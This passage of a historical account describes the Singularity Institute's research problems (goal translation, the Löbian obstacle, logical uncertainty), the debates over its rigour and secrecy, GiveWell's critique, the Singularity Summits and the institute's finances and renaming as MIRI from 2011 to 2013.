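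De Blanc proposed translating each state of the new model into a mixture of states in the old one, then applying the old utility function. The best translation is the one that lets each model most accurately predict the other's observations and the effects of actions. In the test case, an agent wants to stand at the right end of a corridor that it believes has four places, then learns that it has five. The best translation the program found in ten runs from random starting points matched the two ends exactly and split the new middle place almost equally between the two old middle places, so the agent still wanted to stand at the right end.

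This goal was easy to translate because the agent can see when it is at an end. If it had wanted the second place from the left, the same translation would assign full value to the new second place and about half to the middle place, and it is hard to say whether that is correct. De Blanc called the method ad hoc and too slow for large models, and hoped mainly to get others working on the problem.

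The institute's central question was how an AI could rewrite its own code while keeping its goals. There is a simple argument that it would keep them. An AI judges a proposed change by its current goals, so a gardening robot would reject a rewrite that made it care only about rewards, since the garden would suffer. Hibbard proved a version of this result under some standard assumptions.

The argument assumes that the AI can predict what its new version will do. If the new version is more intelligent, the AI cannot work out all of that version's decisions in advance, so it needs a general proof that the new version's reasoning is sound. But the new version will probably use the same logic, so the AI would have to prove that its own proofs can be trusted. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, a system that can prove "if this statement is provable in this system, it is true" can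 also prove the statement itself. A system that could prove that conditional for every statement would therefore prove every statement, including false ones. The institute worked on this problem, known as the Löbian obstacle, from 2013.

Muehlhauser also mentioned logical uncertainty, such as not knowing a distant digit of pi. Standard probability theory gives every mathematical truth a probability of 1, which doesn't help an agent that hasn't done the calculation. An AI trying to predict the output of its new code has the same problem, because a program's output is also a mathematical fact.

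Yudkowsky discussed some of the same problems in his talk at the Singularity Summit in October. He wanted a theory of logical uncertainty for agents with limited time, and a way to derive a utility function from a realistic model of how a person decides. He also wanted to extend Solomonoff induction to use richer logics and to handle "anthropic" evidence, meaning what an observer can learn from its own existence. Solomonoff induction is an idealised method of prediction that considers every computable explanation of the data and favours the shortest.

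A forum commenter argued that some of these problems were unnecessary, because economists already infer preferences from choices and any agent that maximises utility will deal with anthropic questions along the way. The point about economics is only partly right. Economists' methods work best when choices are consistent, and Muehlhauser had said in September that the brain does not seem to contain a consistent set of preferences.

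### Journals, working papers and secrecy

When Muehlhauser invited questions in November, one user asked what he would do about the institute's "perceived and actual lack of rigor". The user wrote that essentially no academics believed it was doing high-quality research. Yudkowsky had said in his talk that building Friendly AI mostly requires a rigorous understanding of general AI. The user argued that if this was true, AI researchers should be able to recognise good work by the institute, but that they did not.

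James Miller, who taught game theory and was writing a book on the singularity, replied that he had read most of Yudkowsky's writings and thought very highly of them. Shulman listed other academics who valued the work, but most were philosophers, which left the question about AI researchers largely unanswered. One of the philosophers, David Chalmers, had called the decision theory a major advance, though he was frustrated that the institute had not done more to explain it to specialists. Shulman conceded that these people were a minority and that the institute had no PhDs on its staff. He blamed recruitment problems, secrecy and the years Yudkowsky had spent writing about rationality. In a related discussion, another user said that even the decision theory results were so tenuous that they mainly clarified what remained to be done.

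Muehlhauser had himself argued the critics' case in March 2011, before he joined the institute, when he urged it to publish in mainstream journals. He argued that this would impress some donors, make the institute more credible, save it from answering the same questions repeatedly and help other researchers to contribute. He changed his mind after moving to the Bay Area in April. In the December video, he said that blog posts and preprints reached more readers than journals, that much of an author's work comes after a paper is accepted, that reviewers dislike strange ideas and that publication takes between four months and two years.

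Muehlhauser's model was the Polymath Project, in which the mathematician Timothy Gowers put an unsolved problem on his blog and announced a solution after 27 people had posted 800 comments over 37 days. Muehlhauser said the institute's decision theory had progressed in much the same way, if more slowly. However, Gowers started with a precisely stated problem whose answer any competent mathematician could check, while the institute was still trying to state most of its problems.

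Muehlhauser also estimated that 30 to 40 papers were "just waiting to be written", with the conceptual work already done. This weakens his argument about delays, because journals can hold up a finished paper for two years, but these papers had not been drafted. The institute mainly lacked people who could write papers. A commenter said that outsiders might reasonably take the lack of papers as a sign of a lack of rigour, and Muehlhauser replied, "I couldn't agree more." He said that only one of the papers he was working on, the one on open problems, could count as significant research progress.

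Secrecy was harder to argue about because outsiders could not see what the institute was withholding. Muehlhauser compared dangerous AI designs to the recipe for a deadly virus, and in 2012 he wrote that much of the technical research agenda should stay secret. A forum user objected that secrecy makes sense only if a small group can solve the problem alone. Otherwise, the user argued, publishing may bring dangerous AI closer but also gives everyone else a chance to find the solution. The user thought the institute's productivity over ten years suggested that a small group could not do it alone.

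Another user wanted outside scrutiny of any future safety proof because cryptographers often prove a system secure and later discover an error in the proof or in their definition of "secure". The user argued that a proof that an AI is friendly would be harder to get right, and that there might not be decades in which to find the mistakes. Shulman's answer was to build a team that would abandon any design it could not show to be safe, but that would not help if the team wrongly believed it had a proof.

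### GiveWell's doubts

Karnofsky had raised the same issue from a donor's point of view in his February interview. He wanted to see patents, publications or successful products as evidence that the team had unusual ability. The institute's publications were in philosophy, and he thought their relevance was questionable. Staff told him that they were trying to publish in academic journals, but that patents and commercial products might help other people build dangerous AI. He suggested harmless products, such as speech recognition or translation software, which would bring in money and test the team's ideas.

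Some supporters had told him that the institute deserved money even if its chance of success was tiny, because so much was at stake. He rejected this as "Pascal's mugging", an argument in which a huge promised payoff outweighs any amount of implausibility. The staff agreed.

In an exchange that GiveWell (2011) published that July, Karnofsky also asked Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a donor to the institute, whether the institute had produced papers or tools likely to help make AI friendly. Tallinn said that he knew little about its research, and that its most important contribution by far was pointing out the problem. This was a good reason to be glad the institute existed, but it did not answer Karnofsky's question about the team.

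The interview later caused a quarrel on LessWrong. Louie Helm said calling it an interview with the institute was a lie. He said Karnofsky had chosen Jasen Murray himself, that Murray knew nothing about the relevant matters, and that none of the institute's leaders had seen the notes before publication. Karnofsky replied that he had asked Vassar whom to meet and that Vassar had sent him to Murray. He added that Justin Shovelain and a donor were also in the room, and that he had included corrections sent by Murray, Amy Willey and Vassar. Helm thanked him and said he had not known these details.

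The published notes support Karnofsky because they include comments by Murray and a correction from Willey. Helm still had a point about the choice of Murray, who ran the Visiting Fellows program and was not the best person to defend the research, but the institute's president had made that choice.

Helm and Shulman also disputed how GiveWell treated very large claims. Karnofsky held that a donor should adjust an uncertain estimate towards what is normal for charities. In an invented example, the typical charity does 1 unit of good per dollar, with a standard deviation of 1, and a rough calculation for a new charity gives 1,000 units, with a standard error of 1,000. If both the spread among charities and the error in the calculation follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, the adjusted estimate is only about 1.001. Helm thought this amounted to disbelieving any charity that claimed to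 be exceptional. Shulman objected that the normal distribution treats extreme values as almost impossible before any evidence is considered, and that a distribution giving them more probability would not shrink the estimate nearly so much. Karnofsky answered that he was asking for strong evidence, and had told the institute how it could provide some.

### Publications and criticism in 2012

By early 2012 Muehlhauser and Salamon had written "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import", which Muehlhauser said summarised much of the institute's reasoning in mainstream academic form. Springer did not publish the book containing the institute's chapters until April 2013, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

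The document on open problems was slower still. Muehlhauser first proposed it as an intern in April 2011. In *Proposal for "Open Problems in Friendly AI"* (Muehlhauser, 2012), he estimated it would take two months of Yudkowsky's time, 150 hours of his own and $40,000 for other researchers. That July the institute told supporters it had outlined its open problems. Yet according to Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky said in October 2013 that he still needed to describe "a bunch of open problems" as quickly as possible, perhaps on Facebook.

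Karnofsky published a longer critique on LessWrong on 11 May 2012, explaining why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the institute. He still doubted the team, and he now also questioned its approach to safety. He thought that letting a powerful AI pursue even a carefully designed goal would be extremely dangerous, and that the institute had neglected "tool" AI, which would work out answers and leave people to act on them. Yudkowsky replied to the argument about tools, and Muehlhauser replied on 10 July, mainly about the organisation and the improvements it had made. In its *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), the institute asked donors to support a move from "a movement-building phase into a research phase".

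## The New York Singularity Summit and the institute's money

The institute founded the Singularity Summit, a conference, in 2006 with the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal. The 2011 Summit took place on 15 and 16 October at the 92nd Street Y, a cultural centre in Manhattan, and brought in part of the institute's income. Helm, posting on LessWrong as Louie (2011), gave the attendance as more than 900. The institute also ran a smaller Summit in Salt Lake City that year.

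### The speakers

The word "singularity" has several meanings, which helps to explain the mixed programme. The science news site PhysOrg described some of them in its report on the Summit, *The future cometh*. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote in 1993 that creating greater-than-human intelligence, in computers or in enhanced people, would bring a change as great as the rise of human life. Kurzweil mainly meant that people would use genetics, nanotechnology and AI to surpass their own biology. The institute's concern, an AI that improves itself, was narrower than either.

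The theme of the 2011 Summit came from Watson, an IBM computer that had beaten two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in February. Ken Jennings, one of the losing champions, and David Ferrucci of IBM gave talks. Dan Cerutti, the IBM executive in charge of marketing Watson, announced a version that would help doctors make diagnoses.

Kurzweil gave the opening address and argued that the evidence still supported his earlier forecasts. He also answered Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, who had argued that month that the singularity was not near. Kurzweil relied on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which holds that the performance of information technology grows exponentially. This was only a partial answer, because Allen had argued that brains become harder to understand as scientists learn more about them, and faster computers do not remove that difficulty.

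Among the other speakers, Dileep George and Scott Brown of the start-up Vicarious compared building AI to the Wright brothers' work on flight. The physicist Alexander Wissner-Gross suggested that a global, human-level AI could emerge from high-frequency trading, and might already have done so.

Some speakers did not expect rapid change. The economist Tyler Cowen argued that the United States was stagnating, and debated the point with Vassar. Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, warned against believing that one's own generation is the chosen one. His warning is a good reason to ask for strong evidence, but it does not rule out that some generation will live through such a change.

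Jaan Tallinn took up the same puzzle at the next year's Summit. According to the summary of his talk that MIRI sent to supporters, he agreed that being born just decades before a singularity looks like an incredible coincidence. He then proposed a model of the universe in which observers should normally expect to find themselves at such a time. The model was based partly on the idea that people may be living in a computer simulation.

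### How much of it concerned AI risk

The talk archive on MIRI's *Singularity Summit* page lists 24 sessions and 25 speakers for 2011. The table sorts the sessions by their titles.

| Subject | Sessions |
|---|---|
| AI and robots, apart from safety | 7 |
| The future of society, and humanity's place in the universe | 5 |
| The economy and technological progress | 4 |
| Mathematics, computation, neuroscience and networks | 4 |
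| Medicine and longer life | 3 |
| Making AI safe | 1 |

Judging by titles, which are a rough guide, only Yudkowsky's talk on open problems was about safety, the institute's own subject. Three other talks may well have touched on it: Tallinn's, the physicist Max Tegmark's on the future of life, and the novelist David Brin's on people who want to "make gods". Even counting those, 20 of the 24 sessions were about other things, including three about Watson and three about medicine and longer life.

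In the argument over the strategic plan, the institute defended the Summit partly as a way to spread its message, but the audience mostly heard about other subjects. A programme devoted to Friendly AI might not have drawn 900 people, and the institute could still hope that some people who came to hear about immortality or Watson would become interested in its work.

Press coverage suggests that this did not happen automatically. Technoverse Blog's *What You Missed at Singularity Summit 2011* (2011) is a good-humoured and often mocking account of more than a dozen speakers. The blogger found the event exhilarating, muddled, revealing and revolting, but would go to another "in an instant". When Thiel complained that Apple's products hide their technology and seem like magic, the blogger replied that the post was being typed on a "magical" MacBook. The blogger was harsher about Cowen, summarising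 him as thinking American society too egalitarian and soft and as admiring nineteenth-century Germany, which the blogger sarcastically said "ended well, of course". The only reader to comment dismissed the speakers as believers in a technical fix for a species that was destroying its own ecosystem.

PhysOrg was much more admiring, and its reporter thought the filmmaker Jason Silva had energised the crowd most. Silva valued the Summit because it "provides an anchor that gives legitimacy to these ideas", which might otherwise seem to be on the fringe of academia. Neither the blog post nor the first of PhysOrg's two articles mentions Yudkowsky's talk. Tallinn's appeal for donations impressed the blogger, who called his presentation the best of the Summit in style.

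The institute discussed AI risk in more depth at a two-day workshop after the Summit. Participants considered whether to speed up whole brain emulation, which means copying a human brain in software. They tentatively answered no, mainly because doing so would bring forward the arrival of machines more intelligent than people. In *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress*, a LessWrong discussion of the workshop's short report, a reader quoted its estimate of a roughly 14% chance of a good outcome if AI designed from scratch came first. This was the collective guess of a small group, and the report acknowledged many shortcomings in how the organisers had collected opinions.

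The same reader asked whether the argument about timing also meant that nobody should speed up AI designed from scratch. Muehlhauser said it did. The reader had already mostly stopped working on decision theory, for fear that the work would help people building dangerous AI as much as those building Friendly AI. Another user replied that if everyone stopped developing the theory of Friendly AI, "we lose automatically".

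### Income and costs in 2011

The institute started 2011 by raising $250,000 for the year's operations. Donors gave $125,000, and two supporters, Tallinn and Edwin Evans, matched it, according to MIRI's *Tallinn-Evans Challenge Grant Success!* (2011).

In February, staff told Karnofsky that the institute cost about $500,000 a year to run. Thiel had given $250,000 of the $500,000 to $700,000 it received over the previous year, or between 36% and 50% of its income. The salaries of the four full-time employees totaled about $226,000, from $36,000 for Salamon to $80,000 for Yudkowsky. The Visiting Fellows program cost another $15,000 a month. Staff described the Summit as slightly profitable. They had no immediate plans for more money, though they thought a team to build Friendly AI could one day cost several million dollars a year. Six months later, the strategic plan listed uses for an extra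 $500,000 a year.

The summer appeal had the same target as the January one, but 19 backers, including Helm, who was not yet on the staff, shared the cost of matching. Donors reached the $125,000 limit near midnight on 29 August, two days early, according to MIRI's *2011 Summer Matching Challenge Success!* (2011). With the matching money, the drive raised $250,000, as January's had.

The institute told donors that matching doubled their impact. That is true only if the backers would otherwise have kept their money and the drive would otherwise have fallen short of the matching limit. If other donors would have reached the limit anyway, an extra gift of $100 adds only $100.

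In December the institute said that the New York Summit had raised over $300,000. A third came from Tallinn, a third from other donors during or just after the event, and a third from ticket sales. The donations are consistent with the Technoverse blogger's report that Tallinn had offered to match $100,000 of donations. The $300,000 is the total before subtracting the cost of the event.

The $100,000 ticket figure is also hard to interpret. It works out to about $110 for each of 900 people, but the institute was charging $635 for a two-day ticket the following summer. Its 2011 tax return shows $282,134 in program income, which in earlier years had come only from the Summit. Sponsorship, the Salt Lake City event and tickets left out of the December figure could all account for the difference.

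The institute had about $500,000 in the bank in December. Its payroll, which was only part of its costs, was about $350,000 a year. It said the $500,000 was almost enough to get through the next year without adding researchers. The figures below come from its Form 990s, as collected in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*.

| | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
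| Donations | $756,002 | $664,211 | $1,006,055 | $1,329,419 |
| Program income | $158,891 | $282,134 | $295,086 | $1,203 |
| Sales of assets | $0 | $0 | $332,324 | $365,806 |
| Total revenue | $914,898 | $946,356 | $1,633,946 | $1,722,383 |
| Expenses | $644,669 | $955,744 | $1,314,099 | $702,093 |
| Net assets at year end | $439,831 | $430,443 | $752,290 | $1,778,189 |

At the institute's 2011 rate of spending, $500,000 would have lasted just over six months, or about nine if the Summit and other programs kept bringing in as much as they had that year. The institute called 2011 its "biggest year yet", and its total revenue was the highest so far. But donations fell by 12% from 2010 while expenses rose by 48%, and the institute ended the year with a deficit of $9,388.

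The institute launched a winter appeal on 27 December to raise $100,000 for a new website, research papers and a bigger Summit. It later extended the original deadline of 20 January by a month. MIRI's *2011-2012 Winter Fundraiser Completed* (2012) reported $143,048.84 from 101 donors, an average of about $1,400. The total would have covered less than two months of spending at the 2011 rate, but it came from far more people than the largest gifts did.

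### Brandon Reinhart's review of the tax returns

One LessWrong reader of the winter appeal thought GiveWell's interview was outdated and instead recommended a review of the institute's finances, *SIAI—An Examination* (Reinhart, 2011). Brandon Reinhart, another forum user, had gone through the institute's Form 990s for 2002 to 2009 that spring. He had no connection with the institute and had never given it money, but he had promised to donate enough to send one person to the Minicamp and wondered whether to give more.

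Reinhart copied the figures into a spreadsheet and checked whether each year's closing balance matched the opening balance plus income minus spending. The 2004 balance was off by less than $5, probably because of an addition error. There was also a gap of $70,179 between the 2005 and 2006 returns. This was close to the $72,000 of program costs described elsewhere in the 2005 return, so Reinhart concluded that the institute had left most of these costs out of its balance and that no money was missing.

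Another discrepancy was a real loss of $118,803, which the institute reported as stolen in 2009 and was trying to recover through the courts. By Willey's figure, gross receipts that year were $631,794, so the theft equaled almost a fifth of them. The theft may help explain the plan's attention to bookkeeping and outside oversight.

Thiel and a few others supplied most of the institute's income, and its conference did not lose money. Reinhart had expected the institute to live on many small gifts and lose money on the conference. In 2007, for example, Thiel gave $125,000, Robert Zahra $123,000 and Brian Cartmell $75,000. The institute had taken in more than it spent in every year except 2008, but its reserves would not have covered a year's costs, so losing a major donor would have forced it to cut back. Reinhart thought the number of donors was growing and wanted the institute to save at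 least a year's expenses.

The Summit had been free until 2008, when the institute began charging admission and seeking sponsors. Income then kept pace with the rising costs, and Reinhart reported that the 2010 Summit was the first to make a surplus. He did not yet have the 2010 return, so this claim was less certain than his figures for earlier years, though staff had told Karnofsky much the same. He admired the Summit, which he thought made the subject respectable and built networks without detracting from the institute's other work. He wrote that losing it "would be a blow to ensuring a safe future".

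His evidence for this was attendance and press coverage, which measure audience size, not what people did afterwards. The donations at the New York Summit that October were better evidence, although half came from Tallinn, an existing donor.

Reinhart noted that a Form 990 shows how much a charity spends on a program but not whether the program works. Even the amount can be hard to find. The 2007 Summit cost $101,577, but the return spread this over several sections. Yudkowsky's 2009 salary was listed as $95,000, which he told Reinhart was too high because the payroll company had included his first month's pay for 2010. Reinhart wanted to know what the researchers were working on, what they would do with more money, and how donors could check the results. He advised the institute to itemise its program costs, report on its research and consider moving somewhere cheaper.

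Reinhart decided to give more than he had promised, though he still had to agree the amount with his wife. The tax returns gave him good reason to think that the institute lived within its means. They could not resolve GiveWell's doubts about the team, and he suggested asking GiveWell for advice as a next step.

### The last Summit and the sale

The 2012 Summit took place on 13 and 14 October at the Nob Hill Masonic Center in San Francisco. MIRI's *2012 Winter Matching Challenge* (2012) lists Kurzweil, the psychologists Steven Pinker and Daniel Kahneman, the animal scientist Temple Grandin and Google's Peter Norvig among the speakers. Muehlhauser gave a talk on the promise and peril of the singularity, but the programme was as mixed as the year before. Coverage again focused on the more spectacular subjects. Mic's *Human Immortality* opened with remarks from the speakers, starting with one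 about not dying and ending with one about Friendly AI as "the key to saving the world".

By then the institute was negotiating to sell the conference to Singularity University, which taught business and government leaders about fast-changing technologies at a campus in a NASA research park in California. Kurzweil had co-founded both the Summit and the university, and was the university's chancellor. Singularity University (2012) announced the purchase on 6 December. It also bought the Singularity Institute brand and the domain singularity.org, and planned to expand the Summit to cover its own subjects, from biotechnology to design. The institute was to help produce the conference in some later years, but the 2012 Summit was the last.

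Muehlhauser described the deal as the charitable equivalent of a founder selling a successful company, and gave Vassar much of the credit. Most of the money went into a separate fund for Friendly AI researchers, and the institute could not spend it on daily operations. On its tax returns, the institute reported asset sales of $332,324 in 2012 and $365,806 in 2013. These were probably payments for the Summit and the brand, since the institute had little else to sell.

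In exchange, the institute gave up nearly all its program income, which fell from $295,086 in 2012 to $1,203 in 2013. Most of that income had gone toward running the conference, so the net loss was smaller. The institute also no longer had to spend months of staff time on an event that was mostly about other subjects. It lost its best occasion for meeting new donors, but donations still rose by almost a third in 2013.

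The sale also meant the institute had to change its name so that people would not confuse it with the university. Muehlhauser added that the meaning of "singularity" had broadened since 2000. MIRI (2013) announced the new name on 30 January. Market research had suggested that a name that revealed little about the institute's work was an advantage, though some supporters might object to this. Researchers had said they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded narrow or "partisan", and had pointed out that an organisation's work can change. The institute moved its website to intelligence.org because it could not get miri.org.
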